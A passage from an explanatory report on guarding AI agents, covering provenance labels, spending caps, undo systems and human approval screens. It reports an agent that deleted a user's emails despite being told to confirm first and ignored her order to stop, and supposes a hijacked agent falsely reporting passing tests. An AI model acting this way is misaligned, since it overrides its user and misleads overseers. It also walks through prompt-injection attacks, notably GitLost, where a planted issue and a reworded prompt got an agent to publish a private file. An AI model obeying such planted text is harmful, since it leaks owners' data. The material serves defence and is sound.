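The gate should look up all three facts itself just before merging, in case a developer has changed the patch since the tests ran. If it relied on the agent's review, a hijacked agent could falsely report that the tests had passed.

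Limits on which files an agent can change are already in use. In GitHub's pull request *feat: implement private-to-public-flows* (2026), which proposes a change to Agentic Workflows itself, a test agent reported that a policy on permitted files had stopped it from pushing changes to a branch.

If the tests fail, the gate blocks the merge and the comment that depends on it fails without running, so the customer doesn't get a message about a fix that was never merged. A request also fails without running if an earlier request in a longer chain fails, or if it depends on something missing or on itself.

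A team can test this in a preview mode, which GitHub calls *staged*. The system shows what it would have done but changes nothing, and it doesn't need the credentials for Jira. A previewed merge doesn't count as a success, so a live comment that depends on it won't run. Comparing a few weeks of previews with the decisions of the team's own developers is an easy way to find bad rules. The previews will show how the agent responds to a hostile ticket only if someone submits one.

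Dependencies don't undo completed operations when a later one fails. If the merge succeeds but the comment fails, the patch stays in the program and the customer isn't told, which is easy to put right. The reverse order would be worse, because the customer would be told about the patch first and a failed merge would not withdraw that message. Workflow authors should therefore choose an order in which stopping halfway does little harm. Some operations start another workflow and hand work to it. The system receives no report of whether that work succeeded, so no other operation can depend on its success.

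Systems also need a rule for what to do when a check breaks. On the same GitHub pull request, the detection program failed to produce a result, which triggered a threat warning for an agent's output. The system still opened the agent's new pull request, but added a note requiring a person to review it before any further automation. Failing open is reasonable there because an open pull request doesn't change the main version. If merges used the same setting, unchecked code would reach users.

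### GitLost

In July 2026, the security company Noma published GitLost, an attack on Agentic Workflows in which the workflow permitted every write. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the workflow started whenever someone was assigned an issue. It read the issue, posted a comment in reply, and could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

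Noma's researchers wrote a public issue that looked like a request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. Among other things, it asked for the text of the README file, a software project's introductory page, in a private repository. The agent fetched the file and requested a comment containing its text, and the writing job posted the comment publicly. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that Noma used its own repositories, so no real organisation lost any data.

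The request was for one comment, and both the operation and the number were permitted. Removing passwords and links from a README leaves most of it intact because it is ordinary prose. The model's own safeguard blocked the instruction when the researchers gave it alone, but a small change in wording got past it.

Press accounts differ on who was at fault. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* treats the problem as a flaw in GitHub's product, while Expert Insights attributes it to a workflow with too many permissions and a safeguard that the researchers could bypass through the wording of their prompts. The defaults support the second view. GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that an agent cannot read other repositories unless someone supplies a personal access token that covers them and configures the workflow to use it.

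However, GitHub had made personal access tokens a normal part of the setup until June, when its *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) announced that the built-in token was enough. Teams that had to create a token may well have chosen a broad one.

There are also good reasons to let an agent read private code. An agent that answers bug reports about a public program gives better answers if it can read the private library that the program uses. However, Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive quoted by InfoQ, advises treating private code that an agent can read as "one well-crafted issue away from public". The leak required access to private data, a stranger's text, and a public place to write, so removing any one of them would have prevented it. Noma advises addressing all three by restricting the agent's permissions, keeping user-written text apart from its instructions,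 and limiting what it can publish.

Nobody has found a way to make a model reliably ignore instructions in what it reads, but a program outside the model can block private data from being posted publicly. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* is therefore too pessimistic when it reports that the flaw has no fix in code. It says Noma proposed a warning in GitHub's documentation instead.

### Labels that travel with the data

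Under a provenance rule, whether a proposed action is allowed depends on where its data came from. Microsoft describes three steps: label each piece of data when the agent takes it in, carry the labels over to anything derived from it, and check them before each tool call. Data derived from several sources keeps the restrictions of all of them. If Alice and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Charlie may read another, only Bob may read a summary of both. Likewise, text based partly on an untrusted source is treated as untrusted.

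GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* sets out the version on which GitHub's system is based. Each agent and each resource has a set of *secrecy* tags *S*, which record where private data came from, and a set of *integrity* tags *I*, which record how far the project trusts it. For an agent *a* and a resource *r*, the rules are:

read allowed ⇔ *S*(*r*) ⊆ *S*(*a*) ∧ *I*(*a*) ⊆ *I*(*r*)

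write allowed ⇔ *S*(*a*) ⊆ *S*(*r*) ∧ *I*(*r*) ⊆ *I*(*a*)

The symbol ⊆ means that every tag in the first set is also in the second. In GitLost, the agent could read a private repository called testlocal, so *S*(*a*) would contain the tag *testlocal*. A public comment has no secrecy tags, so the first condition for writing would be false. The gate would block the comment without checking its text, even if the agent had translated or summarised the README.

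Under these rules, the agent must have the tag before it can read the repository, so it cannot comment in public even if it has read nothing private. In the design Microsoft describes, labels are attached to data as it arrives, so the agent could comment in public until it opens a private file.

When GitHub Next wrote its description, the system tracked secrecy tags but did not yet block anything based on them. By 12 July, five days after the press reported GitLost, GitHub's gateway specification included protections against moving private data to public places. A GitHub pull request merged that day lets a workflow's author switch these protections off. The pull request doesn't mention GitLost, so the protections may have been planned anyway. In strict mode, the default, the system rejects a request to switch off all the protections but still accepts exemptions for named tool servers.

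Integrity tags limit what the agent reads. According to GitHub's manual, integrity filtering ranks content by its author and by whether a maintainer has accepted it. Merged code ranks highest, followed by content from the project's members, then outside contributors, then everyone else. By default, the gateway on public repositories removes anything ranked below members' content before the agent can read it.

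A high trust threshold would hide most hostile issues, but a triage bot exists to read issues from strangers. GitHub suggests a lower threshold for triage, which lets known contributors through but still excludes people with no history in the project. A newcomer reporting a real bug would then get no answer from the bot. A maintainer can let an individual issue through by adding an approval label or, if the project enables it, a thumbs-up. The thumbs-up is risky because people also use it to show agreement, so a maintainer who likes a suggestion may not realise that she has also cleared its text for an agent.

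### What provenance rules cost

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes FORGE, a monitor that records each message, tool call and result, and links it to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. Before an action runs, FORGE follows these links backwards. One of its rules is:

deny ⇔ *sent outside* ∧ *influenced by untrusted input* ∧ *influenced by secret data*

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's document and email her the summary. The document contains an instruction to send internal data to a stranger. The agent reads the document, then a confidential file, and then tries to email an outside address. Both files could have influenced the email, so FORGE blocks it. FORGE would allow an email based only on the supplier's document, because the third condition would be false.

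The first test of FORGE used five attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. When its only protection was a prompt instruction not to leak data, the agent sent the secret file all five times. With FORGE, it never sent the file under any of three sets of rules, and it still completed the harmless version of the task every time.

AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark mentioned earlier, gives a better idea of the downside. In each row below, the agent also received reminders of the user's original request.

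| Protection | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| FORGE's provenance rules | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| A stricter information-flow policy | About the same as FORGE | 33.2% | 34.4% |

FORGE prevented nearly all the successful attacks, but the agent also failed about a quarter of the ordinary tasks that it could otherwise have done. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are and how much harm a leak would do. If one task in 1,000 involves an attack, these figures imply that the rules prevent about one leak for every 1,600 ordinary tasks they cause the agent to fail. A company might accept that for an agent that can publish the company's unreleased code, but it would make little sense for an agent that could leak only harmless information.

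The loss on AgentDojo comes from the provenance rules, which also block harmless actions, and not from the monitor itself. On the airline tasks described earlier, where the rules mostly concerned the booking and the customer's stated wishes, FORGE raised the average success rate of three newer models from 74.7% to 81.5%. Each decision took less than a millisecond in those tests.

Provenance rules can also slow an agent down. The typical run took about 6% longer on AgentDojo, but in the small test with secret files the increase was 35% to 104%, partly because the agent made extra calls to its model after each refusal.

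Much of FORGE's over-blocking comes from its assumption that each output depends on everything the model has read so far. It makes this assumption because nobody can tell which sentence in a conversation led a model to write a particular word. Once an agent has opened one hostile document and one secret file, FORGE flags every later email to an outside address as suspicious, even a note about a meeting time.

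CaMeL, described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), avoids some of this by splitting the work between two models. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to fulfil it. The other, which has no tools, extracts facts such as an email address from untrusted documents. The software that runs the program tracks the source of each value separately and checks it before each tool call. In the meeting example, the meeting time would carry labels only from the calendar it came from.

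CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. This loss is much smaller than FORGE's, but the figures are only roughly comparable because the two experiments used different models and setups. CaMeL's design works best for tasks whose steps are clear from the request, so it is less suited to a triage bot, which has to read an issue before anyone can tell what needs doing.

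### What labels miss

A label records where text came from, which is only a rough guide to whether the text is safe. GitHub Next gives the example of an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account. The attacker's comments get the maintainer's level of trust, so the agent treats them as if the maintainer had written them.

An attacker can also exploit GitHub's ranking without stealing an account. GitHub gives everything in a private repository the same trust level as content from members. But many companies use programs that automatically copy customers' emails into a private ticket system. If one of these programs writes to a private repository, a stranger's email gets the same trust level as a member's content. The program's author could prevent this by giving each imported message the trust level of its sender.

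Secrecy labels can be wrong in the same way. If an employee pastes a confidential plan into a public issue, the plan is labeled public and the agent may repeat it anywhere. Some private information is also supposed to become public. Release notes are often based on work in a private repository, so a strict rule would stop an agent from posting them unless someone approved each release or granted an exemption. A permanent exemption for the release agent would reopen the route that GitLost used.

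Labels also don't indicate whether an action is right. An agent that has read only trusted code can still merge a bad patch or close the wrong ticket.

Finally, the labels have to stay attached at every handoff. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* makes its guarantee conditional on complete mediation and on a record of every relevant influence. If a link is missing, the rules are applied to an incomplete history. In the attack on Cline that Khan describes, the missing link would have been the cache. The nightly job had no record of which job had written the cached files or what that job had read, so it loaded them as if they were Cline's own. Labeling the files as written by a job that had read a stranger's text, and forbidding such files from running next to publishing tokens, would have stopped the attack at that point, even though Claude was already following the stranger's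 instructions.

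## Limits on the size and speed of automated actions

Limits on size and speed can contain wrong actions that provenance labels miss, because they work even when nobody can tell which action is wrong. A daily spending cap stops a hijacked agent and a confused one at the same total, and it also covers failures that nobody has thought of.

### Calculating the worst loss

Suppose that an agent places at most *q* orders a second, each worth at most *v* dollars, and loses at most a fraction *ℓ* of each order's value. If it goes wrong and a stop takes effect *T* seconds later, it has placed at most *qT* orders by then, worth at most *qvT* dollars. The loss *L* before the stop therefore has an upper bound:

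*L* ≤ *q* × *v* × *ℓ* × *T*

If a system places 10 orders a second of $20,000 each, loses 1% on each order and is stopped after 60 seconds, the total loss is at most 10 × $20,000 × 0.01 × 60 = $120,000.

A cumulative cap limits the total directly. If a gate refuses any order that would take the total above *c* dollars, then

*L* ≤ *ℓ* × min(*c*, *qvT*)

The agent in the example places $200,000 of orders a second, so it reaches a $1 million cap after 5 seconds and loses at most $10,000. After that, it makes little difference whether someone notices the problem in a minute or an hour.

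Two other controls fit the same formula. A *holding period* makes each action wait *H* seconds before it takes effect. If a stop cancels everything still waiting, only the actions from the first *T* − *H* seconds do harm. A *staged rollout* reduces *q* by giving a new agent a small share of the work first and the rest later if nothing goes wrong.

| Change to the example | Worst loss |
|---|---|
| None | $120,000 |
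| Orders of at most $10,000 | $60,000 |
| Holding period of 30 seconds | $60,000 |
| Stop after 10 seconds | $20,000 |
| At most one order a second | $12,000 |
| Cumulative cap of $1 million | $10,000 |
| Staged rollout with 5% of the orders | $6,000 |

A staged rollout is poor at catching rare faults. If a fault affects one order in 10,000, a first stage of 1,000 orders has less than a 10% chance of including an affected order.

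The least reliable number in the formula is *ℓ*, because it depends on prices, which the operator can't control, while the operator can set the other three. Enough wrong orders also move the price against whoever places them, so *ℓ* can grow with the number of orders. The cap should count orders when the agent sends them, since a fast agent could otherwise send far more than the cap allows before the market reports the first trades. It should also cover all the operator's agents together, because ten agents with separate caps can lose ten times as much.

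The harm from a ticket or email may be hard to state in dollars, but the operator can still limit how many the system creates. GitHub's limit of five new tickets per run works this way. An engineer could still waste an afternoon on an invented fault, but a single run can't create five hundred such tickets.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a fault in an ordinary, non-AI program cost the broker Knight Capital more than $460 million. Knight accounted for about 10% of trading in listed American shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the findings of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates those markets. Knight neither admitted nor denied them.

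Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight stopped using a feature of the router called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. To switch the new code on, it reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The failure then went as follows:

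1. From 8:01 a.m., one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff didn't generally read such emails.
2. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server ran Power Peg on the incoming orders. Without the count, it kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received.
3. Senior staff noticed a large position building up in an internal account. Their monitoring tool sent no alerts, didn't display the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy.
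4. Trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers then started running Power Peg too.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with unwanted purchases of about $3.5 billion and unwanted short sales (sales of shares it did not own) of about $3.15 billion.

The internal account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. The unwanted position grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a working limit would have tripped within about a second. Knight lost $460 million, about 7% of the position's value. At the same rate, a $2 million position would have lost $140,000, and somewhat more once orders already on their way to the exchanges were included. The limit might also have blocked legitimate trades, since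 the account held positions from several sources. Even so, the difference in losses is a strong argument for connecting a limit to an automatic stop.

The SEC also notes that Knight didn't compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. That comparison amounts to a cap that the customer sets:

*shares ordered from exchanges* ≤ *shares the customer asked for*

Operators of AI agents can set a limit for each task. If a customer asks an agent to buy $100 of a stock, the gate can cap that task at $100, which is far tighter than a daily limit for the whole account.

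Knight had several controls that looked relevant. It rejected prices more than 9.5% away from the best available price, but this check didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, and all 212 orders did. Knight had also installed the new code in stages over several days, but the programme that used the code had not yet started, so the staged installation could not show how the servers would treat its orders.

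Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading. Knight fixed that problem without considering whether other systems could also send wrong orders. General limits are useful because firms tend to fix only the problem that caused the last failure, and the next failure usually has a different cause.

The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges. The case was the agency's first enforcement action under its market access rule.

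### What a firm must check before an order reaches the market

The SEC adopted that rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) applies it to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange or an alternative trading system, including those that give customers that access. The European Union has similar requirements for investment firms that trade by algorithm in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, usually called RTS 6.

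| Control | US Rule 15c3-5 | EU RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Each order | Reject orders outside set limits on price or size | Price limits and a maximum value and volume |
| Totals | Credit or capital limits for each customer and for the broker as a whole | Market and credit risk limits based partly on the firm's capital |
| Speed | Reject orders that break the limits over a short period or look like duplicates | A maximum number of messages, and a limit on repeated executions that disables the system until a staff member restarts it |
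| Emergency stop | No separate requirement, but the limits must block orders | The ability to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately |
| New algorithms | No separate requirement | Limits on instruments, orders, positions and trading venues before deployment |
| Review | Yearly, with certification by the chief executive | Yearly self-assessment and validation |

Neither set of rules specifies numerical limits, so a firm can comply while setting limits that are too loose to help. Certification does not guarantee effective controls either. Knight's chief executive signed a certification in March 2012, five months before the failure.

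The American rule covers customers who direct their own trading through a broker, and its requirements are the same whether a person or a program chose the order. An order from a customer's AI agent should therefore go through the same checks as any other. However, the rule is meant to protect the broker, other traders and the market. An agent could lose a customer's entire savings through small, valid orders without reaching any of the rule's limits, so the customer needs a separate, lower cap.

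Regulators have started to ask whether agents need more than this. Michael Selig, chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, promised a "grounded" approach in October 2026 and asked for the industry's views, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*. EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026) reports that the agency held a panel that month on whether and how its rules apply when an agent trades for someone. EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reports that Selig asked at the same event who is accountable for what such software does.

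The Bank of England has focused on what happens when many agents act at once. In a speech on 30 June 2026, its deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned that agents could make a market crisis worse if they respond to similar prompts in the same way. The Bank is studying this herding with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, according to a Hong Kong press report, 信報財經新聞's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤*. The work includes possible circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or halt trading across a whole market. In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, named collusion between agents and a loss of liquidity as further risks, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). The committee's assessment that month also considered agents at different institutions reacting to similar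 information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

Limits at individual firms don't prevent large combined losses when many agents act at once. If 1,000 agents each have a cap of $1 million and all sell at the same time, they can sell $1 billion of shares without any of them breaking a limit. Trading programs sold simultaneously in this way after a false news report in 2013.

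Professional traders interviewed by St. Clair (2026) in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* expect to have some time to prepare, and gave the risk of rogue agents as one reason their jobs are safe for now. Chmiel's count of agents connected to live accounts shows that retail brokers have moved faster.

### Reversible, compensable and final actions

How tight a limit should be depends partly on whether someone can repair a wrong action. An action is *reversible* if the operator can restore the earlier state exactly, *compensable* if a further action can make up for it at an acceptable cost, and *final* if neither is possible.

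| Pipeline | Reversible | Compensable | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Placing an order that is still waiting | Buying the wrong shares, which the customer can sell at the market price | Sending cryptocurrency to a stranger who keeps it |
| Tickets | Setting the wrong priority | Closing a valid complaint, which the company can reopen with a credit for the delay | Emailing one customer's address to another |
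| Code | Merging a patch that nobody has run yet | Releasing a patch that overcharges customers, who can get refunds | Releasing a patch that deletes records with no backup |
| Publishing | Putting a post in a queue | Advertising the wrong price, which the shop can honour | Publishing an accusation that thousands of people read |

Many actions become harder to reverse as time passes, which moves them to the right in this table. This happens when an order fills or a patch goes out to users. A holding period is valuable because it keeps an action reversible for longer, as Railway's 48-hour delay does for deleted storage.

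*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent's operator can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An activity log may meet the first condition without meeting the others. A deleted post fails the third if an outsider read it before it was deleted.

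Besides the three classes above, their scheme has one for actions with no effect and one for actions that are hard to recover from because recovery needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort. Waghmare and Sufi applied it to 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol and labelled 333 as having no effect. Of the other 203, they labelled 115 as irreversible and only 31 as fully restorable. Any tool without a label counts as irreversible, which is a sensible default.

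These counts are only a rough guide. Sufi later reviewed 148 of the labels, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and agreed with 75. Most of the other ratings were stricter. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might observe a change and who could repair it. Those facts vary between deployments, so a tool's name is often not enough to classify it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) adds another source of disagreement. It counts an action as irreversible if compensation is possible but too expensive, and a large company and a sole trader would differ on what is too expensive.

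### Undo and damage confinement in GoEX

Databases have had undo functions for decades. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed building them into the software that carries out a language model's actions. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to judge the code beforehand. GoEX therefore lets the model act first and gives the user a way to reverse the result.

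With *versioning*, the system keeps the earlier state. For a database, GoEX makes the change inside a transaction that stays open until the user commits or undoes it. For files, it uses the version-control program Git. This makes undo dependable within that database or folder, but other users of the database may have to wait while the transaction is open.

With *reversal*, the system undoes an action by carrying out the opposite one. The model proposes both the action and its undo, and GoEX tries the pair on a small copy of the database in an isolated container before asking the user to confirm. Other people can keep working in the meantime, but the undo may be wrong. For example, deleting a message reverses sending one only if the command deletes the right number of messages. The model also writes the test and builds the copy, so the same misunderstanding could affect all of these and go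 unnoticed.

GoEX keeps a list of undo actions for requests to outside services and records whether each one worked. This is meant to limit the model to one mistake per undo action. One mistake is acceptable for a chat message but not for a large payment, and developers who need certainty can write the list themselves.

When an action cannot be undone, such as sending an email, GoEX relies on *damage confinement*, which limits the harm in advance. Patil and colleagues describe this as setting the user's appetite for risk. A user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not the risk of an agent having access to her bank account. GoEX searches the request for the name of a service and supplies only that service's credentials, so a request to send a Slack message gives the agent access to Slack but not to the bank. This does not limit how many messages the agent sends,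 so it needs to be combined with caps.

### Later work on undo

Much of the later work builds on *sagas*, a database technique from 1987. A saga divides a long job into small steps, each with a compensating step. If a shop reserves an item and charges a card but then cannot book a courier, the saga refunds the card and then releases the item. SagaLLM (2025) applied this to groups of agents. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises it for asking a model to find the compensating step and its inputs, because an invented refund number would leave the customer without her money. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) avoids some of this by making compensation part of the policy. Permission for an action also covers its compensation, and actions that have none require explicit authorisation.

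Other systems decide when to undo actions or how long to delay them. STRATUS, as summarised in *POLAR* (2026), has an undo agent that records completed steps and can reverse them, depending on the problem's severity score. *Cordon* (2026) separates an agent's local changes, which it can roll back, from messages and other external effects, which it holds until the whole task is ready to commit. Like GitHub's recorded requests, holding external effects is a drawback for agents that need a reply before they can continue.

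*NaSh* (2025) proposes that outside services offer their own way to undo actions. Each reply would include instructions for reversing the action and a deadline for doing so. If one service calls others, the earliest deadline would apply to the whole chain. An agent's operator could then set the holding period for later steps so that it ends before that deadline. But this depends on thousands of companies changing their software, and rollback is still rare even in research. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back actions.

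A working undo can also destroy other people's work. In one experiment, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, then changed another paragraph and undid the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy erased the later change every time. A three-way merge, which compares the original with both sets of changes, removed only the agent's edit. When both changes were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

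A similar problem occurred with code. After an agent committed a change to a Git project, a contributor committed another. The usual command for undoing the latest commit then undid the contributor's commit and left the agent's in place, although the contributor's file stayed on disk. In the file experiment, undo restored the starting state perfectly, so a test that checks only for that would miss the damage. Before undoing an action, the system should check whether someone else has since changed what the action affected.

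### When limits do harm

Caps don't stop wrong actions that fall within them. An agent with a cap of $1 million a day that loses 1% of that amount each day will lose $10,000 a day, or $2.5 million over 250 trading days. A weekly or monthly cap on losses would catch this sooner, as would regularly comparing the agent's results with what the operator expected. Lowering the daily cap also helps, but it has to stay above the amount needed on the busiest legitimate day.

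Attackers can also use a cap to block a service. If an online shop limits its assistant to $5,000 of refunds a day, fraudsters could use up the limit by noon, and honest customers would get no refunds until the next day. Separate caps for each customer make this harder, though not for someone who can open many accounts.

Stopping can be dangerous too. Suppose an agent sells $1 million of one company's shares and plans to buy $1 million of a competitor's, so that a general rise or fall in the market has little effect. A stop between the two trades leaves the customer exposed to those market moves. A stop halfway through a software release may leave servers running incompatible versions. If many trading agents stop at once, other traders have fewer parties to trade with.

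A good stop therefore does more than switch the agent off. As the Interactive Brokers example showed, withdrawing an agent's access can leave its orders waiting in the market, so the stop should cancel those too. It can then allow only orders that reduce the remaining position:

allow ⇔ |*position after the order*| < |*position before it*|

The operator also needs to decide in advance who may restart the agent and in what state. Knight's staff kept looking for the fault while the router was still trading, and their attempted repair made the problem worse. The SEC concluded that the staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

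Finally, delay costs money. If *p* is the chance that an action is wrong and that someone catches it during the holding period, *x* is the loss this avoids, and *d* is the cost of waiting, then holding is worthwhile when

*p* × *x* > *d*

For a $20,000 payment and a one-in-1,000 chance, the left-hand side is $20. Making a supplier wait a day for its money probably costs less than that, as long as the invoice isn't due. Delaying an urgent security patch by a day can cost far more, because attackers may exploit the flaw during the delay. Holding periods therefore suit invoices better than urgent patches. A team can instead release an urgent patch quickly to a small share of its servers first.

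## When a person has to approve

A holding period helps only if somebody uses it to check the action. Many systems therefore hold certain actions until a person approves them, and OWASP recommends this for high-impact actions. The protection this gives depends on what the reviewer can see and how many requests they have already reviewed.

An approval step needs a gate that holds the action until a person approves it. Telling the agent to ask first is not enough, because an agent with only an instruction in its prompt can still act without asking. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher instructed an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

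### What a reviewer needs

An approval request should show the exact operation and its arguments, taken from the gate's own record, because a hijacked agent may describe a transfer as something harmless. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most production prompts show a raw command on a single line, and some ask whether to allow an action but give no context. Even the exact command may not show what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

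Sometimes the problem with a request lies in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. A hostile note from a vendor leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, so a reviewer who sees only this request will probably approve it.

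Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions. Half the requests were unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original restriction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
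| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

For the invoices, the last screen showed that the attachment was built from raw rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer still had to compare this with the user's restriction. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, reviewers using either of those screens approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests. Real reviewers would also see far fewer unsafe requests than these volunteers did, so they would probably be less alert.

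At 33 seconds each, reading the evidence for 200 requests takes nearly two hours, so a reviewer who has 20 minutes will skip it. If nobody answers a request in time, the system should usually treat it as refused.

The reviewer also needs the authority to refuse. An employee whose manager complains about every delay, but never about a bad approval, has a good reason to approve everything. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls oversight "an organisational design problem before it is an interface one", and redesigning the review screen will not change this employee's incentives.

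Finally, the action that runs must be the one the reviewer approved. A gate can enforce this with a rule such as:

execute ⇔ *operation and arguments match the approved ones* ∧ *approval not yet used* ∧ *approval not expired*

The KedgeFlow gateway described earlier makes the first two comparisons. For files, the arguments should include a fingerprint of the contents, since an agent with permission to send report.csv could otherwise rewrite the file first. As with merges, the gate should also repeat its fixed checks just before execution.

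### When review pays

Let *e* be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, *c* the share of wrong actions that a reviewer catches, *L* the loss from a wrong action that goes through, and *r* the cost of one review. On average, a review prevents a loss of *e* × *c* × *L*, so it pays when

*e* × *c* × *L* > *r*

Dividing by *c* × *L* gives the error rate above which review pays:

*e* > *r* / (*c* × *L*)

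If a review costs $4, the reviewer catches 80% of errors and an error costs $1,000, review breaks even at an error rate of 4 / (0.8 × 1,000) = 0.5%. At an error rate of 1%, reviewing 1,000 actions costs $4,000 and prevents eight of ten errors, which saves $8,000. At an error rate of 0.2%, the same $4,000 saves only $1,600.

The size of the loss matters just as much. For a $50 refund, review pays only if more than 10% of refunds are wrong, whereas for a $100,000 payment one error in 20,000 is enough. This supports asking for approval above a certain amount. If the operator can undo the action, *L* is only the cost of undoing it, so review is most valuable for irreversible actions.

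Reviewers also refuse some legitimate actions. If they refuse a share *f* of these, and each refusal costs *d*, review pays when

*e* × *c* × *L* > *r* + (1 − *e*) × *f* × *d*

In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people using the last screen refused 14.2% of legitimate requests. If each of these refusals cost $10, the break-even error rate in the first example would rise from 0.5% to about 0.7%.

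The formula compares review with no review, so it can make a poor screen look good. Suppose a reviewer's time costs $60 an hour. A decision then costs about 27 cents on the plainest screen and about 55 cents on the last, fuller screen. With a $1,000 loss and the catch rates from the study, both screens break even at error rates below 0.1%. Compared with the plainest screen, the fuller one costs 28 cents more per decision and catches 30.8 percentage points more of the unsafe requests, so it is worth the extra money once the error rate exceeds about 0.09%, ignoring the extra refusals.

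### When reviewers tire

The share caught, *c*, can fall during a session. In an experiment with Anthropic's coding agent, described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The table applies these figures to the $4 review and the $1,000 loss.

| Share of errors caught | Error rate above which review pays |
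|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5% |
| 40% | 1.0% |
| 17% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 8.0% |

An operator can use the formula to decide when a reviewer should stop. If *c*ₖ is the share caught on the *k*th review of a session, that review pays as long as

*c*ₖ > *r* / (*e* × *L*)

With an error rate of 1%, the right-hand side is 40%. If a reviewer starts at 80% and loses one percentage point with each request, the first 40 reviews are worthwhile and the 41st breaks even. After that, someone else should take over, though sending fewer requests would be better.

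Few operators know their value of *c*. They can measure it the way Anthropic did, by occasionally replacing a real request with a dangerous one that will never run and recording whether the reviewer refuses it.

### Approval fatigue and automation bias

*Approval fatigue* is the tendency to stop reading approval requests when there are too many. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of the prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By August 2026 the figure was 97%. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, which suggests they do read some requests. But people also reject plans because they prefer a different design, so the rejection rate doesn't show how many dangerous plans they would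 catch.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

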